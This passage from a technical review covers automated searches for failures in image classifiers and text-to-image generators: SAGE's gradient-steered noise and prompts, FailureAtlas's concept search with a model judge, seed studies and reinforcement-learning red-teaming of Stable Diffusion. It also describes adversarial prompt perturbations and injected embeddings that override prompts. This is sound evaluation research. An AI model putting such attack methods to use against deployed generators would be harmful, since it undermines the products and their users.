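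One search compared an ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it to class names. Starting from the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron", the search produced a plain waffle that CLIP still labelled "waffle iron". CLIP also labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge". A search that used the prompt as the correct label would have counted all of these as correct answers, but comparing the two classifiers revealed the errors.

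In another comparison, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that one classifier labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass.

CLIP made the same mistakes on similar real photographs from a large web collection. It also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge". The result on these labelled images is strong evidence of a real weakness, and it required no retraining. *DASH* (2025), a method for finding objects that vision-language models wrongly report seeing, includes a similar check. It counts an error as systematic only if it finds enough similar real images, so it can miss real errors on scenes that are rare online.

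### What an improvement after retraining shows

Hayden and colleagues cite better accuracy on real photographs as evidence that their guided images are realistic. This is somewhat convincing, because training on mostly ruined or mislabelled images should not have doubled accuracy on ImageNet-A compared with training on unguided images. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, also found that generating difficult images directly gave better classifiers than earlier methods, with 3.4 times fewer images on ImageNet-100 and eight times fewer on the full ImageNet.

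But such a result is a single number for a very large set, so it can't confirm that any particular image was a failure. The Pets experiment used 110,400 generated images. If one in ten of them, about 11,000, no longer showed the right breed, the other 99,000 could still improve the classifier. The set also included images that the classifier already got right.

Extra training images can also help for reasons unrelated to the tested model's failures. Yeo and colleagues tested this with two wildlife classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, by training each on images made to mislead it or on images made to mislead the other. The ResNet reached 84.0% with its own images and 83.9% with the transformer's, compared with 72.9% with images from a generic prompt. So nearly all of its gain came from something other than targeting its own weaknesses, perhaps the unlabelled photographs from the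 test locations that had guided both sets. The transformer did benefit from its own images, reaching 77.2%, compared with 72.6% with the ResNet's and 73.1% with the generic prompt.

Their depth experiment had a better control, a set of images made with random prompt arrays. On corrupted test pictures, the error was 4.96 after training on those images and 4.36 after training on images made to raise the loss. This is good evidence that guiding generation with the tested model's loss produced more useful images. On clean pictures, the same training raised the error slightly, from 2.38 to 2.49.

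Training on images that expose a real failure may not improve the model. On a bird dataset, Yeo and colleagues' learned prompts misled the classifier, but training on the resulting images helped no more than training on images generated with the prompt "nature", and it did worse when they added more images. The generated images had unusual styles that did not appear in the test photographs. A tester who judged failures only by whether retraining on them helped would have discarded these.

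Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, improved a segmentation model without relying on generated failures. They used street and aerial scenes in which every pixel has a label. Their program finds the regions where the model is most uncertain, keeps those pixels unchanged and generates new surroundings. Only the real pixels count towards the training loss. The average overlap between predicted and correct regions rose by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points on three datasets.

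A tester could use the same construction to look for failures. If the model recognises a bus in the original photograph but misses it when the same pixels appear in a new street, the label for those pixels is still known, and someone would only have to check that the new surroundings make sense. This needs no labelled failures, but it does need photographs with labelled regions, and a single street scene can take 90 minutes to label.

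Labelled failures could become useful once a first search has produced some. Wang and colleagues replace the gradient with directions learned in advance from labelled examples of the target. On small photographs, their method generated images 16 times faster than the leading gradient method for ordinary classifiers. They used it to generate images with chosen classes and visual properties. A tester could try using confirmed failures as the target to produce more of the same kind quickly.

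## Finding the generator's own failures by optimising its noise and prompt

Gradients from a classifier can also expose failures of the image generator itself. In 2023 Liu and colleagues built SAGE (Searching Adversarial Failures in Text-guided Generative Models), a program that changes the prompt or the starting noise until the image no longer matches the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, DeepFloyd and GLIDE, and the GAN StyleGAN-XL. These models are all old now, and newer generators may no longer have some of the failures they found. Anyone running such a search today would still face the obstacles they met.

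### A score for a missing object

Every SAGE prompt starts with "A photo of a [class]", where the class is an ordinary object such as a cat. This fixed opening gives a program one thing to check, which is whether the picture contains a cat. SAGE does this with several image classifiers. If $P_i(x)$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the object, the score is

$$D(x)=\sum_i \big(1-2P_i(x)\big).$$

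Each term is −1 when the classifier is certain that the cat is there and 1 when it is certain that there is no cat. The search raises $D$. (Taken literally, the paper's update rule and its definition of $D$ would together push the score the wrong way, so anyone rebuilding SAGE should check the sign.)

The score requires no labelled failures, but it only works for objects that the classifiers can recognise, and it doesn't account for anything else in the prompt.

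### Getting a gradient to the starting noise

To steer the noise, SAGE draws a random latent code $z_T$ and adds a change $d$, which starts at zero. It then repeats

$$d \leftarrow d + 0.05\,r\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_d D)$$

up to 500 times. The sign function moves every number in $d$ by the same amount, up or down. The random factor $r$, between 0 and 1, helps the search get out of dead ends. No number in $d$ may go beyond −1 or 1.

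The gradient has to travel back through every denoising step, and it tends to shrink on the way. If each step removed a tenth of it, only about 0.003% would be left after 100 steps. SAGE therefore adds $d$ a second time, 20 steps before the picture is finished:

$$z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d.$$

The gradient can now reach $d$ through just the last 20 steps. After the search, SAGE removes this shortcut and generates the final image from $z_T+d$ as usual.

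The shortcut gives only an approximate gradient. It measures how $d$ would change the picture if it entered near the end, but the same change to the starting noise may not have the same effect. Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pictures with and without the shortcut and found that the classifier's top label differed in only 0.02% of pairs. This suggests that the shortcut hardly disturbs the picture, but doesn't test whether the gradient points the right way. The final pictures are better evidence of that, because they were drawn without the shortcut and still failed.

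They also tried entry points from 1 to 40 steps before the end, with 100 searches for each. Up to 30 steps, every search produced a picture in which the classifiers no longer found the object. At 40 steps, only 86% did, because the gradient had weakened. Entry points very near the end tended to change the picture's style but not the object's outline. People confirmed 69% to 78% of the searches as real failures, depending on the entry point, a difference that could be due to chance.

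Later methods have made such searches use fewer computing resources or change the pictures less. HyNeA recomputes intermediate values so that it can use the full gradient. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes a newer shortcut that steered starting noise against a classifier in 30 optimisation steps and changed the pictures less than the methods it was compared with.

### Turning a gradient into words

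A gradient can't be applied directly to a prompt, because there is no word halfway between "chasing" and "tracking". But a program can gradually change a word's embedding, the array of numbers that the text encoder makes from it. SAGE uses this to build a prompt one word at a time:

1. The language model LLaMA proposes at least 100 words that could follow "A photo of a cat".
2. The program creates two trainable embeddings, one for the next word and one for the word after it.
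3. It moves both to raise $D$, with a small reward for keeping the first one close to one of the proposed words.
4. After up to 100 steps, it picks the proposed word closest to the first embedding and adds it to the prompt.
5. It repeats this until the sentence is complete or ten words long.

The second embedding lets the program look ahead, since a word that causes no failure by itself may make one much easier to reach with the next word.

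For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran a greedy search, which tried all 100 proposals and always took the one that lowered a classifier's confidence most. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 6.4% of its searches as successful, compared with 59.8% for SAGE. A search counts as successful if more than 10% of 100 random pictures fail. That is a low bar, but the prompts that passed it had an average failure rate of 67.5% by human judgement.

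Some of the prompts were not natural language. In a separate run, rejecting prompts that people found unnatural lowered the success rate from 58.6% to 56.3% with LLaMA, and from 60.5% to 48.0% with the older GPT-2. The choice of language model therefore mainly affects whether the prompts are ones people would type.

The search gets easier if the program adds an embedding to the prompt without matching it to real words. One such embedding made the prompt "A photo of a cat" always produce a car, and some overrode many different prompts. Users can't type an embedding, so this matters mostly for software that accepts embeddings directly.

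Other searches produce text that people could type but probably wouldn't. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used gradients to find small prompt changes that made the main subject disappear or blend with something else, and succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) appends odd characters to the prompt, chosen by trial and selection rather than gradients, and attributes the weakness to CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion. These attacks reveal more about the text encoder than about the failures ordinary users will meet.

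### Searches that fool the classifier

The hardest obstacle for Liu and colleagues was that, at first, most high-scoring pictures still showed the cat. Each gradient step moves in the direction that raises $D$ fastest, and exploiting a weak point in the classifier is often easier than getting the generator to leave out the cat. A strange colour scheme or a faint texture may be enough to fool the classifier.

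Their first remedy was to combine different kinds of model: a vision transformer, an object detector, and a classifier that held the record on a benchmark of corrupted photographs. The search still found pictures that fooled all of them at once, mainly by changing the picture's style drastically.

So they trained another classifier that takes only outlines as input. The Canny edge detector, a standard program, makes these outlines by drawing thin lines wherever a picture's brightness changes sharply. This classifier can't react to colour and reacts little to fine texture, so the search usually has to change the object's shape to lower the classifier's confidence.

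They tested the edge classifier's effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 40 searches. People confirmed 13 of 40 failures (32.5%) without the classifier and 31 of 40 (77.5%) with it, a difference far too large to be chance. Because the comparison changes only one component, it is the clearest evidence in the paper that the value of a search depends on its oracle.

The main experiment consisted of 512 searches over 20 kinds of object. Three of seven graduate students scored each picture from 1 (unrelated to the prompt) to 5 (a precise match), and an average below 3 counted as a failure. For 76% of the pictures, the three scores were identical or one differed by one point. The baseline is an ordinary gradient search for noise and the greedy search for prompts.

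| Generator | Method | Noise: classifiers miss the object | Noise: people confirm | Unusual latent codes | Prompts: people confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Baseline | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 6.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepFloyd | Baseline | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 52.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% | 70.7% |
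| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% | takes no prompt |

Liu and colleagues summarise this by saying that over eighty percent of the failures found were the generator's own. That is true for three of the four generators, but for DeepFloyd a quarter of the candidate failures were false. For Stable Diffusion about a fifth were false, even with four kinds of classifier and a search designed to avoid them.

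The classifiers also made the opposite mistake of passing bad images. When SAGE used the prompt "A photo of a cat drawing a flower", the classifiers missed the cat in only 6% of the images, but people rejected 95% of them. Stable Diffusion had generated drawings of a cat and a flower, so the classifiers detected the cat even though the images didn't match the prompt. A tester who relied only on the classifier score would have discarded one of the worst prompts in the study.

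### Prompts that Stable Diffusion misread

Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually gives a good picture for "A photo of a cat and fish". For "A photo of a cat fighting fish", 97% of its pictures have no cat, because it treats "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. The other generators did not make this mistake. "A photo of a cat tracking bears" has no such double meaning, but 96% of the pictures still have no cat. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because some actions are rare in real photographs and others require the animal's body to bend in ways the generator draws badly. The choice of action makes a large difference. "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" failed 66% of the time, while "A photo of a cat playing with dogs" failed only 29% of the time.

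They sorted the prompts into ten types and compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, which uses a large language model (T5-XXL) as its text encoder. These are the failure rates for five of the types, by human judgement:

| What the generator gets wrong | Example | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | An unidentifiable animal chases the dog | 66.3% | 50.1% |
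| Which noun a verb belongs to | "A cat drawing a flower" becomes a drawing | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Which noun an adjective belongs to | The adjective describes the wrong object | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object | The two merge, as in a wine bottle with a cat's head | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with strong associations | The name of a people dominates the picture | 73.3% | 38.6% |

For the other five types, Stable Diffusion failed on 95.5% of pictures for prompts with numbers, 89.5% for viewpoints, 87.3% for parts of objects ("cat feet" gave furry human feet), 80.7% for several objects together and 71.8% for fractions such as half a cat.

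The search selected these prompts because they fail, so the rates don't apply to all prompts about numbers or viewpoints. This selection can also distort the comparison between generators, because almost any other generator will do better on prompts picked for failing on Stable Diffusion. But it would not explain why DeepFloyd improved so much more on verbs and adjectives than on actions. Liu and colleagues attribute that difference to DeepFloyd's better text encoder, which is plausible, although the two generators differ in other ways. With actions, DeepFloyd more often drew everything the prompt mentioned but made it look strange or distorted, which suggests a problem with producing the image rather than interpreting the prompt.

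### Two kinds of bad noise

With the prompt fixed at "A photo of a cat", some latent codes produced pictures so distorted that people could not recognise anything in them. The distortion remained when the prompt changed. Starting from such a code, Liu and colleagues gradually widened the range of each number in it and found a connected region around the code where any other code gave similar distortion.

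When the search targeted a particular class, it produced distorted pictures that people found meaningless but that both an ordinary and a hardened classifier recognised as that class with high confidence. For example, a white texture with black spots passed for a Dalmatian.

Other latent codes gave a natural-looking scene without the object, usually a background where one might expect it. To find these codes, SAGE needs an extra classifier that separates natural pictures from distorted ones. The classifier must be trained on examples of distorted pictures, so this part of the method depends on a simple kind of labelled failure, though the search for distortion could supply the examples.

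Liu and colleagues also measured how often generators leave out the object when given plain random noise. They ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by how quickly SAGE made generators fail on them, chose five common but fragile ones (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp), and produced 25,000 random images with each generator.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
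| Searches that found a failing code | 32.0% | 41.5% | 96.5% |
| Relative size of the failing region | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Random pictures that failed | 2.7% | 9.2% | 50.5% |

They conclude that the search can measure how stable a generator is. Three generators are too few to establish this, since an unrelated measure would put them in the same order one time in six. At a failure rate of 2.7%, a tester needs only about 37 random pictures on average to see a failure. For these classes, steering was most useful for showing which ones were fragile. After that, random sampling was enough to find failures, and it also gave a failure rate.

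### Whether steered noise still looks random

Liu and colleagues call their latent codes "non-outlier", meaning a random draw could have produced them. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers follows a bell curve, and limited the mean and variance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 12.7% of the codes failed these checks. About 5% of random codes would fail the Shapiro–Wilk test alone at the threshold they used, so the steered codes look only slightly unusual.

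However, these checks ignore where in the code each number sits. A random code with its numbers sorted from smallest to largest would pass every check, although no random draw would ever look like that. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) gave FLUX, a newer generator, the prompt "A car" and noise whose values had the right distribution but were arranged in a pattern. The resulting picture was visibly degraded. Steering by gradient could easily introduce such a pattern, because neighbouring parts of a picture tend to push the noise in similar directions.

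A Fourier transform can detect this by breaking the code down into patterns of different widths. In random noise of $N$ numbers, the strength of each pattern divided by $\sqrt{N}$ averages about 0.89, whatever its width. If broad patterns in a steered code are much stronger than that, the search has probably left the kind of noise that the generator was trained on. Leaving that noise may have caused some of SAGE's distorted pictures. Liu and colleagues report that random sampling can also produce distorted pictures, but they don't say how often.

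Optimising noise has caused similar problems in other work. In *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in missing parts of 3D objects, the new parts became more distorted the longer the noise was optimised. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimised noise to make pictures more varied, but this sometimes produced blurry pictures or plain backgrounds that scored well.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Its search steered noise codes until a detector of generated images failed, which worked for 164 of 200 seeds. The steered codes were scattered among random ones and did not form a separate cluster. But a code that has moved only a little from a random start will lie near random codes whether or not it contains a pattern, so this is weak evidence that the steered codes contain none.

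### Seeds that fail in ordinary use

This doubt doesn't apply to studies of random seeds, because they don't steer the noise. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random noise, and the same seed always gives the same noise.

Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of four objects of various kinds, with 480 pictures for each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right number of objects in 41.0% of pictures and the worst in 28.3%. On kinds of object they had not used before, the same two seeds scored 38.3% and 17.5%. The gap seems to come from layout, because each seed tends to put objects in the same parts of the picture. A seed that tends to produce a two-by-two grid has room for four objects, while one that crowds them into a corner loses some. A vision-language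 model did the counting, and crowded objects are also harder to count, so part of the gap could come from counting errors.

Choosing the three best of 100 seeds raised accuracy on new prompts from 37.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy depended far more on the number of objects, falling from 75.0% for two to 16.7% for six.

Other seeds affect the image in the same way for almost any prompt. Xu et al. (2025), in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, found some that consistently produced grey pictures, large skies or borders around the image.

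Newer generators still show the effect. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0 that succeed or fail depending only on the seed. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) reshaped the random noise for FLUX and compared picture scores on three sets of prompts. On two sets, pictures at the 20th percentile gained about as much as the average picture, which suggests a general improvement more than the repair of bad seeds. On the third, they gained 1.71 points against an average of 0.51, as one would expect if bad seeds had been lowering some scores.

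*VisualPrompter* (2025), on the other hand, concludes that seeds hardly matter. Over five seeds, FLUX-dev's average score across many prompts was 79.7, with a deviation of only 0.21. But a seed that works well for four apples and badly for a dove on a basketball can have the same average as any other, so seeds could still make a large difference on single prompts. The result does suggest that few seeds are bad for every prompt.

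### Does a bad latent code matter if nobody draws it?

Image generators usually fail on hard prompts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reviews work in which the noise that produces several objects correctly occupies only small, scattered regions, so users rarely draw a good latent code.

With a simple prompt such as "A photo of a cat", how much a rare failure matters depends on how people use the generator. Someone who draws fresh noise for each picture and throws away the odd bad one loses very little. A company that generates ten million pictures a day would see a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a day. If a product always starts from the same few seeds and one of them is bad, it affects every customer, however rare such seeds are overall.

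Some software also no longer uses purely random noise. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first builds a rough picture from the prompt, then turns it into the starting noise to make the result follow the prompt better. Programs that optimise noise for beauty or variety move even further from a random draw. Such a program could reach a bad region that random noise never reaches, so its developers have a reason to look for one.

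Without any of these uses, a single steered code is mainly a clue for the people who train the generator. The chance that a user will draw it has to be estimated separately, and SAGE's finding that the code sits in a connected region shows only that this chance is above zero. Prompt failures are easier to act on because anyone who types "A photo of a cat tracking bears" will almost certainly see the failure on the first try.

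## Finding the generator's own failures by searching over concepts

SAGE built prompts word by word and kept the ones that failed, which leaves a tester with a scattered list of bad prompts. To find out which things a generator can't draw, a tester can instead work through a vocabulary, trying each object alone and then in different colours, materials or poses. Each test covers one concept, such as "wooden table", and measures the generator's success rate over many pictures with different starting noise.

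One bad picture of a table may come from unlucky noise, but if 15 of 25 pictures are bad, the generator has trouble with the concept. However, each concept needs 25 pictures, and the number of concepts grows very quickly when you combine words.

### How FailureAtlas works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the team behind Detect, built *FailureAtlas* to make such a search affordable. It has six steps:

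1. A language model lists entities (things such as a clock) and attributes (such as a colour, a material or the weather). The researchers add common terms from two existing datasets and remove duplicates, which leaves 758 entities and 437 attributes. A language model also marks which pairs make sense.
2. The program tests every entity alone, then with one attribute, then with two. The two attributes must come from different categories, so nothing is both big and small.
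3. A template turns each combination, called a node, into a prompt. The generator draws 25 pictures from it.
4. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, acts as the judge. It answers one multiple-choice question about the entity and one about each attribute. The options include up to five similar words, "Others" and "Can not answer".
5. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the node counts as an error slice.
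6. The program then skips every longer combination that contains the failed node. If "screwdriver" fails, it never tries "red screwdriver".

Without restrictions, the vocabulary would give about 72.5 million nodes. The rules in steps 1 and 2 reduce this to 7.36 million, and step 6 removes most of those.

Skipping also means each reported slice is the shortest description that fails, so a tester can see which word caused the failure. Skipping relies on the assumption that adding an attribute makes an image harder to generate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an extra word can sometimes help by making a prompt less ambiguous, but they consider this rare.

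The 80% in step 5 is a share of answers. With $n$ pictures and $m$ questions per picture, the success rate is

$$s=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ about picture $i$ matches the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose all 25 pictures for "wooden table" show a table but only 15 show a wooden one. That makes 40 matching answers out of 50, or exactly 80%, so the node passes although 40% of the pictures are wrong. With two attributes, one of them can be wrong in 60% of the pictures and the node can still pass. FailureAtlas therefore misses some failures that users would notice, especially in longer prompts.

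### What the search found

Chen and colleagues ran the full search on two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the faster SDXL Turbo.

| Prompt contains | SD1.5: nodes tested | SD1.5: error slices | SDXL Turbo: nodes tested | SDXL Turbo: error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity only | 758 | 162 (21.3%) | 758 | 91 (12.0%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84.1%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72.0%) |
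| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44.0%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37.3%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56.3%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42.3%) |

SDXL Turbo has 1.8 times as many slices as SD1.5 although it failed less often at every level, so Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. A weak generator fails on short prompts, and the program then skips the longer ones. A generator that failed on every entity would have only 758 slices, fewer than either SDXL Turbo or SD1.5. The first row gives the fairest comparison because both generators were given the same 758 prompts.

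Failure rates are lower with two attributes than with one because the program combines only attributes that passed on their own. The pooled success rate may add to the difference, since it allows a single attribute to fail more often when there are more questions.

The vocabulary covers about 90% of the entities and attributes in two prompt collections that Chen and colleagues did not use to build it. It leaves out proper nouns. Each prompt contains only one entity, so the search could not have found "a cat tracking bears".

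### How much the predictor saves

SD1.5 alone required about 11 million pictures. Generating them would take about eight months on one graphics card at the 1.9 seconds per picture that Maryam and colleagues measured.

To find failures sooner, FailureAtlas trains a small network on the nodes already tested to predict a node's success rate from the text embeddings of its words. It tests the nodes with the lowest predicted rates first and retrains the network every 10,000 nodes. This works because failures cluster. For instance, if a generator can't draw a dog making one large movement, it often fails on other large movements too.

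Among SD1.5's two-attribute prompts, the program found 10,000 slices after testing about 12,500 nodes, a hit rate of 80%. Since 44% of the tested nodes at that level failed, a random order would have needed about 22,700 nodes, so the predictor made the search about 1.8 times faster. It helped almost as much over a longer run, in which the program found 50,000 slices after testing about 65,000 nodes, compared with 113,500 for a random order.

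Even a perfect predictor could have made this search only 2.3 times faster, because nearly half of all nodes failed anyway. A predictor could speed up the search much more for a generator that rarely fails, but it would have fewer failures to learn from.

The predictor learns from the judge's answers, so it doesn't need failures labelled by people, but it also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge often rejects correct pictures of grey objects, the program will test more grey objects and report more false slices.

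### How many slices could be the judge's mistakes

To test the judge, Chen and colleagues drew five pictures for each entity and attribute and compared the judge's answers with people's. The judge and the people agreed 96% of the time on entities. On attributes, they agreed 84% of the time according to the paper's main text and 86% according to its appendix.

Suppose that a generator draws an attribute correctly every time, and that the judge wrongly rejects it in 16% of pictures, independently for each picture. On average, the judge will reject four of 25 pictures. The attribute falls below 80% if it rejects six or more, which has a probability of

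$$\sum_{k=6}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.16^{k}\,0.84^{25-k}\approx 0.20 .$$

With the appendix's figure of 86%, the probability is 0.13. So if FailureAtlas scored attributes separately, it would report a failure for 13% to 20% of the attributes the generator drew perfectly.

It pools the attribute answers with the more reliable entity answers. A node with one attribute then fails only if at least 11 of its 50 answers are wrong. With error rates of 4% for entity answers and 16% for attribute answers, the expected number of wrong answers is five, and the probability of 11 or more is 0.8%.

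Both calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. Some attributes are hard to judge from any picture. For example, the vocabulary includes temperature, and a photograph of a spoon rarely shows whether it is cold. Chen and colleagues also write that the number of queries to the judge equals the number of nodes. If one query covers all 25 pictures, a single misreading could affect all 25 answers.

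The table compares independent mistakes with the opposite extreme, where the judge gets a question right for all 25 pictures or wrong for all of them. The last two columns estimate the share of SD1.5's reported slices that would be false if every node that passed had been drawn perfectly.

| The judge's mistakes | Perfect one-attribute nodes that fail | Perfect two-attribute nodes that fail | One-attribute slices that are false | Two-attribute slices that are false |
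|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each picture | 0.8% | 1.4% | under 1% | 2% |
| The same for all 25 pictures | 19% | 32% | 5% | 60% |

The one-attribute slices hold up fairly well in both cases. Only about 21,400 of these nodes passed, which implies that the judge had few perfect nodes to reject. The two-attribute slices, which make up 54% of SD1.5's total and 75% of SDXL Turbo's, are much less certain. The 60% figure is probably too high, because an attribute that the judge always rejects would already have failed alone and never reached the two-attribute level. But the headline totals could still be far too large.

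The agreement figures also combine good and bad pictures, so the judge's error rate on each is unknown. If half of the test pictures showed the attribute correctly and all the disagreements were about those, the judge would reject 32% of good pictures, twice the rate assumed above. If the judge instead mostly erred by accepting bad pictures, there would be fewer false slices but more missed ones.

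A tester can correct for this by measuring the two kinds of mistake separately. Let $a$ be the share of correctly drawn attributes that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrongly drawn ones that it accepts. If the judge reports a success rate of $q$, the estimated true rate is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

With $a=0.84$ and $b=0.05$, a reported rate of 70% means a true rate of about 82%. People have to label correct pictures to measure $a$ and incorrect ones to measure $b$, so labelled failures are still needed here even though the search doesn't use them.

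Chen and colleagues' 2,185 attribute pictures would be enough to estimate $a$ and $b$ overall, and roughly for each of the 29 attribute categories, but five pictures are too few to estimate them for a single attribute. A tester could get more labels from collections such as *FineGRAIN* (2025), in which people graded five diffusion models on 27 kinds of failure. *ImagenWorld* (Sani, 2026) found that judge models come close to human rankings of pictures but are weaker at identifying specific errors, so the corrections may need to be large.

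The formula corrects an average but doesn't identify which individual slices are false. To find that out, people would need to inspect a random sample of slices at each level.

Chance also affects nodes close to the threshold. If a generator draws an entity correctly 82% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, a test with 25 pictures will still score it below 80% in 29% of cases. Chen and colleagues argue that 25 pictures are enough because more pictures changed the success rate by less than 0.6% on average. This is weak evidence, because each new picture tends to move a running average less than the one before. A tester can reduce this error by generating 25 new pictures for each slice near the threshold.

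### Failures and scarce training data

SD1.5 was trained on LAION-2B-en, a large public collection of web images with English captions. Chen and colleagues searched one million random entries for the words in their vocabulary and found that the entities and attributes that SD1.5 handled badly were rarer on average. They attribute a slice's failures to scarce data if the slice's frequency is below a chosen fraction of the average for prompts of the same length.

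This is reasonable evidence of a correlation, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't show that collecting more pictures would fix the failures. The averages can also mislead. A few very common words raise the average frequency, so most entities will probably fall below it whether they fail or not. Rare things may also be harder for the judge to recognise, which would strengthen the correlation without any fault in the generator.

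Some fairly common entities also failed, including "badminton" and "sensor". For "badminton", SD1.5 often distorted the racket or the shuttlecock. Small, thin objects like these may be hard to draw however many examples a generator is trained on.

### What newer generators get wrong

Chen and colleagues also looked at two newer generators, SD3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev, but they report only examples and no slice counts.

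SD3.5 often drew a red tomato when prompted for a pink one, although it could draw a purple one. It also had trouble drawing rubber bands and an exact number of scissors. Flux.1 had trouble drawing bent keys and rarely changed a camera's shape when prompted for a square one. It also often failed to draw a grey camera, but succeeded with other colours. The grey camera result needs checking, because many cameras could be called either "grey" or "silver", and the judge has to choose one answer.

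The pink tomato and the square camera resemble older failures. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane for "paper helicopter" and a round cake for "oval cake". In each case the generator seems to have replaced an unusual combination with a more common one. This would fit the scarce-data explanation, but Chen and colleagues analysed the training data only for SD1.5.

*Diff-Aid* (2026), which describes a method for making FLUX and SD 3.5 follow prompts more closely, provides independent evidence of the difficulty with counting. In one of its failure examples, neither the original generator nor the improved version drew exactly five stop signs.

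FailureAtlas tests only things that the prompt mentions, so it can't detect something the generator keeps adding unprompted. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents an evolutionary program that finds such additions by searching for the text that best describes the generated pictures. If the prompt never mentions a hat but the recovered description keeps including one, a person can check whether the generator has a systematic bias. The program did better than evolutionary search over separate words and ran 10 to 100 times faster than search guided by a language model.

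### Learning which words cause failure

Before FailureAtlas, *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) used reinforcement learning to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 for poor pictures and social bias. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to choose.

The state is one of 21 unfinished prompts, such as a person "writing a book". The action fills its gaps with one of three adjectives, one of three professions and one of three places, which gives 27 combinations. One result might be "a unique scientist writing a book in a classroom". The program gets a higher reward for a worse picture.

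Their main algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the value $Q$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

$R$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The second term matters in a game because one move affects the next. Here the program picks the next prompt at random, so the words chosen for one picture don't affect later ones, and the task is close to estimating an average reward for each combination of words.

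In one version, the reward came from about 1,000 human ratings. People scored each picture from 0 to 10 for bias and for quality, and the program multiplied the two scores to get the reward. If 10 means high quality, as the description suggests, this favours pictures that are biased but well drawn, which conflicts with the stated aim of finding the worst quality.

The other version's reward was the mismatch between the picture and the prompt, as measured by CLIP. Sagar and colleagues consider CLIP an effective substitute for people because the program learned similar choices from both rewards. But a picture of a male scientist matches the word "scientist" well, so CLIP's score would not reveal the bias if every scientist were male. That bias appears only across many pictures, which is a good reason to score each concept over many.

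DQN found 85 failures, while five simpler strategies found between 18 and 31. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the simpler strategies learned which unfinished prompt to use, while DQN learned which words to add, and the count may include the same combination many times. There were also only 567 possible prompts, so at the reported speed of about 1.5 seconds per step, a program could have tried each one once in 14 minutes.

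In a follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), Sagar and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the unfinished prompts, which increased the vocabulary from 61 words to 1,310. GPT-4o also scored how badly each picture matched its prompt. A screening step removed words whose total reward was below average.

They then compared DQN with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C. DQN mostly chooses the action with the highest estimated value, while the other two learn a probability for each action and sample actions from those probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly an algorithm spreads its choices.

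| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times it chose its favourite combination | 812 | 26 | 47 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 5.95 | 5.60 |
| Total reward | 362,130 | 444,624 | 437,238 |

Sagar and colleagues recommend DQN for finding one failure quickly and the other two for finding a wider range. But DQN looks worse when judged by total reward. If all three ran for the same number of steps, PPO's 23% higher total means that DQN had settled on a combination that was worse at producing failures than PPO's average choice.

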